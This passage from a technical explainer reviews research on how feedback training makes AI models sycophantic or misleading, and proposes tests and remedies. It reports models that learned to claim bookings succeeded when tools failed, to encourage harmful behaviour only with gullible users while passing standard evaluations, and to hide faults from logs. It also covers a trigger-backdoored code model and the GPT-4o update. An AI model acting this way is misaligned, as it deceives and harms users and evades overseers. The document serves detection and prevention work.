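| **Agent lacks the passage** | Guessing, or admitting ignorance if the judge rewards that | Convincing arguments for either answer |

The original question-answering runs mostly paired an uninformed agent with a judge who couldn't check its answers, while the repaired run paired an informed agent with a judge who could. Neither tested an informed agent with a judge who couldn't check, which is the situation people usually worry about in RLHF. The programming run comes closest, because its agent saw most problems in full and its reward depended on only two easy tests. According to the LessWrong version of the critique, it would be somewhat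 surprising if truncation explained most of that result. The programming result is probably the strongest part of Wen and colleagues' evidence, although it rests on ten evaluators and no one in this exchange has rerun the experiment with the truncation fixed.

An agent's ignorance may also make misleading output harder to detect from inside the model. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when given a trigger. It did little better than guessing on their own trained model. They conclude that a detector that works on deliberately induced deception may not work on unintended deception. But when an agent can't work out the right answer, its internal activity may contain nothing that marks its answer as wrong.

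Deployed assistants also sometimes lack facts. A coding assistant explaining a crash without the logs is in much the same position as the agent with a shortened passage. If its users can't check the explanation either, training on their ratings will favour explanations that sound right.

### When the model can tell its judges apart

Annotators are usually anonymous to the model, but users often reveal a lot about themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on simulated users' reactions in four kinds of conversation.

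| Conversation | What tended to earn good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user describes a personal problem, such as drinking | Supporting what the user wants to do | Encourage the harmful behaviour |
| A user wants a booking, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| A user asks whether to try something risky | Getting the user to try it, which the simulation made a good experience | Leave out the drawbacks |
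| A user asks a political question | Agreeing with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The conversations started from 128,000 different prompts on 28 topics. In each round, a language model played the users and scored the replies. Training then made the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely. The starting model had been through safety training and rarely behaved badly, though it sometimes did when asked about risky activities. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

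The booking case closely resembles the installation log in Lang and colleagues' example, because no user can see that the tool has failed. It is much less plausible that every user would reward encouragement in the conversations about personal problems, so Williams and colleagues divided the users into two groups. The "gameable" users, whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. The other users, whose descriptions suggested independence, preferred good advice. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour with them while behaving properly with everyone else. It also did this in a variant whose descriptions did not mention gullibility.

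Such a small share is enough because the agent can tell the groups apart. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and encouragement earns 1 more than good advice from them and 1 less from everyone else. An agent that treats all users alike would lose an average of 0.96 per conversation by encouraging them, so it learns to give good advice. An agent that picks up the cues can encourage only the gameable users, gaining 1 from each and losing nothing with the rest. The optimum of regularised RLHF is also separate for each prompt, so a group's rarity affects how quickly the agent learns the best reply to it, but not what that reply is.

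Average scores are bad at revealing this kind of behaviour. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity on their trained models, the scores often barely changed. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no different from the starting model. Mixing safety data into the training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful replies. Random checks of real conversations would also have trouble, because if 2% of users are affected, a checker needs to sample about 150 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

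Language models used as judges could recognise open encouragement of harmful behaviour, but they did less well with subtle steering, such as raising doubts about whether a trip is a good idea. The trained model's own reasoning was no more dependable. When Williams and colleagues had the model reason before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user.

This experiment used only simulated users, which Williams and colleagues designed to be gameable. They describe their set-up for risky activities as unrealistic. The results show that a model can learn during training to find and exploit such users if they exist and leave cues. The experiment doesn't measure how many real users give high ratings to replies that harm them.

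### Sycophancy and warranted agreement

There is more data from real people on sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. In existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. People and the models trained to predict their preferences sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one. Optimising against those preference models sometimes made answers less truthful.

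Later results vary widely with the test. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. Those requests were designed to expose the problem, so we can't infer from this rate how often it occurs in ordinary use.

Counting false statements can also miss some of the ways a model misleads its readers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. After RLHF, the evaluator gave more than 80% of responses its top rating, a 48% increase. All four kinds of misleading language also became more common on the paper's marketplace test. An assistant that writes "the crash no longer occurs" about a fault it has merely hidden would pass a check of its factual claims.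 Testers therefore have to ask readers what they concluded, as well as check whether the statements were true.

Counting all agreement as sycophancy would overstate it, because the user is often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore count agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim called for correction or qualification. They applied this rule to three sets of human preferences. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

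| Source of preferences | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers writing as users) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (website visitors) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement in these data is therefore reasonable, with one large exception. Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred disagreement. A forecast about a trained model needs to account for who supplied the preferences and what they were asked to judge. Wen and colleagues' general reward model, for example, was trained on Chatbot Arena data.

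Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models with 3,298 messages written to invite misplaced agreement. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of such agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A previous conversation that revealed personal details also raised that rate, even if it came from a different person, whereas a long, impersonal text lowered it slightly. Personal context therefore seems to make the models more agreeable in general, and not only by letting them tailor their answers to the particular user.

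These measurements are among the newest available, but they come from a controlled test with synthetic users and one reply per conversation. A language model graded the replies, and its grades matched human labels about 92% of the time. If its mistakes are unrelated to whether a profile is present, they probably make the effect look smaller than it is. If the grader is more likely to label replies as agreeing when they mention personal details, part of the 7 points could be an artefact. The 14-model comparison measures how context changes the output of finished models, so it doesn't show whether training made them sycophantic.

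Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with a language model as the judge instead of a person. They wrote scoring instructions that emphasised values such as empathy or supportiveness, and trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the resulting scores. After 1,000 steps, misplaced agreement was 2.95 points higher than with instructions that played down the same values. The researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to increase misplaced agreement. Randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

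### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case from a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

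OpenAI's training combines several reward signals. This update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

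OpenAI released the model after it did well in automated evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' impressions.

This kind of A/B test measures approval, so it can't independently check a model trained partly to earn approval. The testers had less data, but they were judging something closer to what OpenAI wanted.

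The episode fits the prediction that user feedback can reward agreement over accuracy. We can't tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no measurements of sycophancy from before and after the update. There is also no public evidence that the model singled out susceptible users, as models did in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

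### A test protocol

The following procedure would test whether a training run has made an assistant more misleading.

1. Before training, write down who will judge the outputs, what earns the reward and whether the false positive rate should rise. Scoring known right and wrong outputs with the reward model and applying the condition from Shapira and colleagues gives a cheap first prediction.
2. Take the exact text that the agent receives, after any truncation, and have a competent person answer a sample of the questions from it. Do the same with the text that the judge receives. Record how many questions each could settle.
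3. Set aside test questions whose answers experts have established without time pressure. Include the personal details and earlier messages that real users would supply, and make sure that small groups of interest appear often enough to study.
4. Train a second copy of the starting model on true correctness, with the same inputs. If its accuracy comes nowhere near the share of questions that step 2 found answerable, fix the training before drawing conclusions about the readers.
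5. Have people similar to the eventual readers judge outputs from the starting model and both trained models. Give them the time and tools that real readers have, hide which model produced each output, and show nobody the same question twice.
6. Report correctness, approval and the false positive rate for each group of users, using only questions that both versions got wrong for the last of these. Ask readers what they concluded from the output, to catch statements that are true but misleading.

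The number of questions a test needs depends on how accurate the assistant is. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 40% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 390 wrong outputs from each version. A rise from 41% to 65%, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, requires about 65. Collecting 390 wrong outputs takes at least 1,560 questions if the assistant is wrong on a quarter of them, and at least 7,800 if it is wrong on one in twenty. Judgments by the same evaluator tend to resemble one another, so a real test needs more outputs than these estimates, as well as a reasonable number of evaluators. Testers of very accurate assistants may have to choose harder questions, which limits what they can conclude about easy ones.

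Using the same judge for training and testing can invalidate the result, even if the sample is large enough. If the reward model used in training overrates confident answers, it will also rate the trained model's confident errors as improvements. A different language model may have the same weakness, so testers need to check its verdicts against those of human experts on the kinds of error the test is meant to find.

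If the model, the prompts and the reward all change at once, it is impossible to tell which of them caused a difference. Chandna and colleagues had this problem with their repaired experiment, partly because each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days. When a full set of runs would take too much computing time, changing one thing in a smaller model is better than changing several in a large one.

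The choice of evaluators can distort the measured false positive rate. Wen and colleagues started with 45 people for question answering and kept 35, after removing those who did badly in a training phase, particularly by agreeing with the model blindly. This was reasonable for comparing two versions of a model, since the same people judged both. But ordinary users include people who agree blindly, so the experiment's rates may understate how often ordinary users would accept a wrong answer under the same conditions.

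Finally, first-time evaluators can't show how an assistant's regular users will read it, because they haven't had the chance to learn its habits or to stop checking its work. If the assistant will learn from live feedback, testers have to repeat the human part of the test with experienced users and new questions some weeks after each major update.

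## Changing what the agent learns

When a test shows that training has made an assistant more misleading, its developers can change what the judges know, when they rate, how the reward model uses their ratings, the penalty for a false message, or the number of senders. The right choice depends on which part of the game produces the error.

### What the judge knows

If raters accept wrong answers because they can't check them, developers can give the raters more time, better tools or the missing evidence. In the repaired question-answering experiment, accuracy rose once both the agent and the reward model could read the whole passage, although the new model and prompts may have helped. Code reviewers can use a second model to look for bugs. Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained such critics for *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers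 did, but they also reported some that didn't exist.

Not every rater has to check. In the crash example, the correct answer scores 0.6, while the wrong one gets 0.7 from raters who don't check it and 0.5 from those who do. Suppose the reward model learns the average and β is 0.05. If a quarter of raters check, training raises the wrong answer's share from 20% to 40%. If half check, the share stays at 20%, and if three-quarters do, it falls to 8%.

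Raters also need to know what the agent can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. A rater who assumes the car drives perfectly will prefer the short road, and training on that preference could send a less capable car over the edge.

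The researchers tested whether such beliefs affect ratings by having 138 people compare videos of a simulated car driving cautiously and driving faster. People who had first watched the car crash chose the cautious video more often than people who had first watched it drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video beforehand.

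In a separate simulation, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often an agent moved at random and how often its raters thought it did. When half of the moves were random, raters who knew this produced an agent with an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for raters who expected no random moves. But when 10% were random, raters who expected none produced a better agent than raters who knew the true rate (3.11 against 1.47), so accurate beliefs aren't always best. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an agent's known limits and showing them its latest behaviour during training.

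A wrong briefing can harm people's feedback as much as a correct one can improve it. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang randomly told 211 people that the ground on a map was either stable or slippery, then asked for feedback on a character's planned routes past a series of holes. Everyone had the same goal, but the instructions changed what people understood about the ground and shifted their feedback by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. This happened whether people compared routes, corrected them or blocked them with obstacles. Similarly, a reviewer who wrongly thinks that a database retries failed writes will probably approve a patch without error handling, whichever form her feedback takes.

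Shaheen and colleagues doubt that watching the outcome would always correct such a belief. A cautious person may never let the agent take the route that would prove her wrong.

### When the judge rates

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that ratings collected during an interaction train a system to win immediate approval. Developers can wait to collect ratings until the consequences are known, but that may take months, and some of the consequences may be harmful. *RLHS*, by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, simulates the consequences instead.

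In the paper's main experiment, a chatbot advises a customer who can't see all the features of three products. The customer, played by a language model, decides what to buy. A language model then simulates what happens next, for example that the new television doesn't have the 8K resolution the customer needed. The simulated customer rates the chatbot only after this step. The simulation must not depend on what the chatbot claimed, or the simulated television might have 8K resolution just because the chatbot promised it. Leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt is one way to prevent this.

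The researchers scored each purchase by its true value to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. A Llama 2 model trained on immediate ratings received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the true value was −0.71. When the model was trained with simulated hindsight, the rating was 0.41 and the true value was 0.18. The simulator doesn't have to be especially good, since the true value was still 0.12 when the researchers used the chatbot's own, smaller model as the simulator.

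They then had 200 people use Llama 3 chatbots trained in these two ways.

| | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after buyers learned whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on buyers returning the product | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, so those ratings alone would not have shown the difference. Training with hindsight also helped on tasks outside shopping. On a set of hallucination tests, which measure how often a model makes things up, average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

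These results come from a favourable case, because a single hidden fact settled whether a purchase was good and the buyer learned it straight away. People who bought nothing received no further information, so they wouldn't find out later that a chatbot had talked them out of a good product. A reviewer who rejects a sound patch has the same problem.

Faults in software can also appear long after a rating. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially as the judge waits longer, though sometimes slowly. If each week matters 10% less than the one before, a judge who rates after eleven weeks may still miss up to 31% of the total value (0.9¹¹).

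### How the reward model interprets ratings

Sometimes developers can't improve what raters see but know what raters are likely to overlook. Suppose a reviewer values valid code at 1, and a security vulnerability subtracts 3. She rates ten programs, all valid and all vulnerable, but notices the vulnerability in only one. She gives that program −2 and the other nine 1 each, for an average of 0.7. Developers who assume she saw everything would conclude that a vulnerability subtracts only 0.3.

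*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, by Leon Lang and Patrick Forré, proposes matching each rating with what the evaluator believed she was rating. The nine ratings of 1 then count as ratings of code without vulnerabilities, and the rating of −2 shows that a vulnerability lowers the rating by 3. The reward model can subtract 3 for every vulnerability, including those she would miss.

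If she had never noticed a vulnerability, her ratings would fit any penalty for vulnerabilities, or even a reward for them. Lang and Forré call this the ambiguity, and they prove that it disappears if the sets of features she believes she has seen are varied enough to reconstruct, by adding and subtracting them, every set that can occur. She therefore has to notice every relevant kind of fault sometimes, but not every time.

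To apply this, developers would need one representation of what the agent did and another of what the evaluator believes it did. Lang and Forré suggest taking both from a language model's internal activity, fitting the reward to the evaluator's version and then applying it to the full one. If the evaluator can't see something, developers could give the model only what she saw when fitting the reward, which in the CUDA example is the log. The reward model would then score the full record, including the hidden error.

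If the reviewer sees everything but misunderstands it, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of the model. They describe this part as speculative, and the paper doesn't test it. A prompt may change what a model writes without making its internal activity resemble the evaluator's beliefs. The approach could also confuse beliefs with values. If the reviewer noticed a vulnerability but didn't mind it because the program was for private use, a model that assumed she had missed it would penalise something she accepts.

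A known preference for a surface feature is easier to correct. If raters overrate confident answers by 0.2, developers can subtract 0.2 from the scores of confident answers. In the crash example at β = 0.05, this lowers the wrong answer's share from 65% to 3%. *ODIN* (2024), by Lichang Chen and colleagues, corrects for a preference for length by giving the reward model two outputs. One learns to track length, the other learns to be uncorrelated with it, and developers use only the second to train the policy.

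Such corrections can remove raters' good judgment along with their errors, because longer answers are sometimes better. The amount to subtract should therefore come from pairs of answers that are equally good by an independent standard, rather than from all of the raters' preferences.

### Measuring the bias first

How strongly a person updates their beliefs is harder to measure than a preference for length, because nobody can observe beliefs directly. In *Bias Detection via Signaling*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024) infer it from what people do.

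They begin with two coins that look the same. One is fair and the other lands heads 90% of the time. Someone picks one at random and flips heads. Her probability that the coin is fair should fall from 50% to 36%. She can now pay $1 for another flip of the same coin that returns $1.40 on heads, which is a good bet because the chance of heads is 76%. If she cares only about her average winnings and refuses, she must still think the coin is at least 46% likely to be fair. She has moved at most a quarter of the way to the correct belief, so her α is no higher than 0.25.

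The same idea works for the reviewer in the patch example, who starts at 25% and merges at 60%. To learn whether her α is above or below 0.7, testers take patches whose quality they already know and recommend all the sound ones and one-ninth of the unsound ones. They tell her this rule, and 75% of the recommended patches are sound. With an α of exactly 0.7, her belief after a recommendation would be

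0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.6,

which leaves her indifferent. If she merges, her α is at least 0.7, and if she refuses, it is at most 0.7. The rule recommends a third of patches, so the testers need an average of three patches to get an answer. Chen and colleagues prove that no other test does better in the worst case, even one that adapts to her earlier responses.

Testers can then use binary search to estimate her α. If α is between 0.47 and 1, four tests narrow it to a range of about 0.03 and use 10 to 14 patches on average. If α is below 0.47, she refuses every patch, so the test can't measure it.

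Real reviewers are less consistent, so testers would have to repeat each step many times. A refusal may also mean that the reviewer wants more certainty than the testers assumed. The testers can check this by telling her that a patch has a 75% chance of being sound, which leaves her no updating to do. If she still refuses, her cutoff is above 75%.

### What false messages cost

Developers can discourage false reports by checking some of the agent's reports and deducting a penalty from its reward when one proves false. This requires claims that someone can check. "All 212 tests pass on this version" is easier to check than "the fix is robust".

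Training can make answers easier to check, as Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a model to write correct solutions to school mathematics problems that a smaller model would accept. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging its solutions. The researchers also trained a model to write wrong solutions that the smaller model would accept, and people became worse at judging those. Training a model to convince a checker therefore helps only when the reward also depends on the answers being correct.

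In the patch example, suppose the developers thoroughly check a random 20% of merged patches and deduct a fine *F* for each one that the assistant called ready but that proves unsound. A false report that leads to a merge then earns, on average,

1 − 0.2*F*.

The fine for a false report has to be above 5. With a fine of 3, a false report still earns the assistant 0.4, so it keeps calling every patch ready. With a fine of 6, a false report loses the assistant 0.2, so it learns to recommend only sound patches. The reviewer then merges 25% of patches and gains an average of 1 per patch. The checks cover only 5% of all patches. If each check takes as much effort as writing a fix, checking reduces that gain by 0.25, to 0.75.

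Alternatively, the developers could tell the reviewer that only 25% of the patches the assistant called ready were sound. A reviewer who had taken its reports at face value would stop merging, and her average result would improve from −3.5 to 0. But she would write fixes even for the sound patches, because the assistant's reward still gives it no reason to distinguish them from the others. The developers could also score whole policies after reviewers have seen up-to-date accuracy figures. The assistant would then learn the persuasion model's 60% rule, which produces more merges but no gain for the reviewer.

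| Remedy, for a reviewer who began by taking reports at face value | Patches merged | Sound share of merged patches | Reviewer's average gain, before the cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 25% | −3.5 |
| 20% checks, fine of 3 | 100% | 25% | −3.5 |
| 20% checks, fine of 6 | 25% | 100% | +1 |
| Past accuracy, same training | 0% | none merged | 0 |
| Past accuracy, training on whole policies | 41.7% | 60% | 0 |

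The two remedies work well together, since random checks also supply the accuracy figures.

The right fine also depends on how much the assistant knows. So far it has known whether each patch is sound. If it knows only the probability, it will recommend any patch whose chance of being sound is above 1 − 5/*F*. A fine of 6 puts this cutoff at only 17%, so the assistant would recommend many patches that the reviewer wouldn't want. A fine of 12.5 raises it to the reviewer's own cutoff of 60%. The assistant then loses one and a half times as much from merging an unsound patch as it gains from merging a sound one, the same ratio as for the reviewer. A fine of 50 would raise the cutoff to 90%, and the assistant would withhold patches that she would want to merge.

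None of this affects an assistant trained only against a frozen reward model, unless the developers add the results of the checks to its reward.

### A second sender

Developers can also add a second AI system that earns a reward when the judge rejects the first one's answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), reasoning that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

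Opposed interests are not enough by themselves. A critic that earned 1 whenever the reviewer sent a patch back would call every patch broken, just as the assistant calls every patch ready, and she would learn nothing from either. The critic becomes useful if it has to produce a failing test that she can rerun, because it can't do that for a sound patch. Suppose it finds such a test for a share *d* of the unsound patches. If it finds none, her confidence in the patch is

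0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75(1 − *d*)),

which reaches 60% when *d* is 78%. A critic that finds 90% of the unsound patches lets her merge 32.5% of all patches. Of these, 77% are sound, and she gains an average of 0.55 per patch.

This fits an older result in economics. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that when senders can withhold facts but not invent them, competition between senders with sufficiently opposed interests can protect even an unsophisticated reader.

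In the best-known experiments, judges also had evidence they could trust. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had people judge debates about a passage they couldn't read, but the debaters could use verified quotations from it. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found less consistent benefits in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), which used language models as judges. Debate clearly beat having the judge answer alone when the judge couldn't see the source text, but results were mixed on tasks where no text was hidden from the judge.

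Debate doesn't remove a judge's existing bias either. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19. Judges were 10% more accurate with two opposed AI advisers than with one. The improvement was 15.2% for judges who started with mainstream beliefs, but only 4.7% for sceptical judges.

A dishonest debater may also build an argument so complicated that its opponent can't find the flaw. In the patch example, if this lowered the critic's success rate from 90% to 70%, the reviewer's confidence when the critic reported no fault would fall to 53%, and she would stop merging. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras address this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). They prove that, under certain assumptions about the stability of the arguments, an honest debater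 can win without much more computation than its opponent. The result is theoretical, and a trained debater might not find the winning strategy.

### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Training favours whatever still scores too high after a correction. In the crash example, suppose 15% of the starting model's answers are wrong and confident, 5% are wrong and very long, and the rest are correct. Both kinds of wrong answer deserve 0.5, but raters give them 0.7. The developers know about the confidence bias and subtract 0.2 for it, but have missed the length bias.

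| | Correct | Wrong and confident | Wrong and long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| β = 0.05, no correction | 35% | 49% | 16% |
| β = 0.05, confidence corrected | 67% | 2% | 31% |
| β = 0.02, confidence corrected | 10% | under 0.1% | 90% |

At β = 0.05, the correction nearly doubles the share of correct answers, but also the share of long wrong answers. With stronger optimisation, the remaining bias undoes most of the benefit. In both cases, a developer who measured only confident errors would think the problem was solved.

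Checks and fines can have a similar effect. Suppose that, of every 100 patches, 25 are sound, 50 have obvious faults and 25 have subtle faults that the checks find only half the time. With a fine of 6, recommending an obviously faulty patch loses 0.2 on average, but recommending a subtly faulty one still earns 0.4. The assistant learns to recommend the sound patches and the subtly faulty ones, so half of its recommendations are wrong. The checks catch half of those errors, so its measured accuracy is 75%. A reviewer who trusted that figure would keep merging and lose an average of 0.5 per patch. She would still do better than without any checks, but she couldn't tell from the accuracy figure why she was losing.

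Correcting the person can also cause an error if the agent is already compensating for her. If the doctor who used to add 2 to every severity score learns to stop, a system that still subtracts 2 will make all her diagnoses 2 points too low. Developers should therefore repeat the full human test after each correction and look for errors that the correction didn't target.

### Choosing a first remedy

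| Symptom | Likely cause in the game | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators accept more wrong answers, even when they work carefully | They can't observe the state | Give them the missing evidence or better tools |
| The agent's errors stay the same when the reward changes | The agent lacks the facts | Give the agent the evidence and reward it for admitting ignorance |
| Users approve at first and complain later | The reward comes before the consequences | Collect ratings after real or simulated outcomes |
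| Failures disappear from the logs but still occur | The judge sees only part of what the agent did | Record events on a machine the agent doesn't control |
| Answers become longer or more confident but not more accurate | Raters share a bias | Measure it on answers of equal known quality and correct the reward |
| Merges rise while the sound share of merged patches falls | The reward doesn't depend on the state | Check merged patches at random, with a fine larger than the reward divided by the chance of detection |
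| Reports become vaguer after the developers introduce fines | Vague claims escape the fine | Require a specific, checkable claim before a merge |
| Reviewers ignore reports that are accurate | They don't know the agent's record, or they update too little | Publish its accuracy, then measure their updating strength |
| Only some groups of users get misleading answers | The agent can tell its judges apart | Have independent judges rate conversations from each group |
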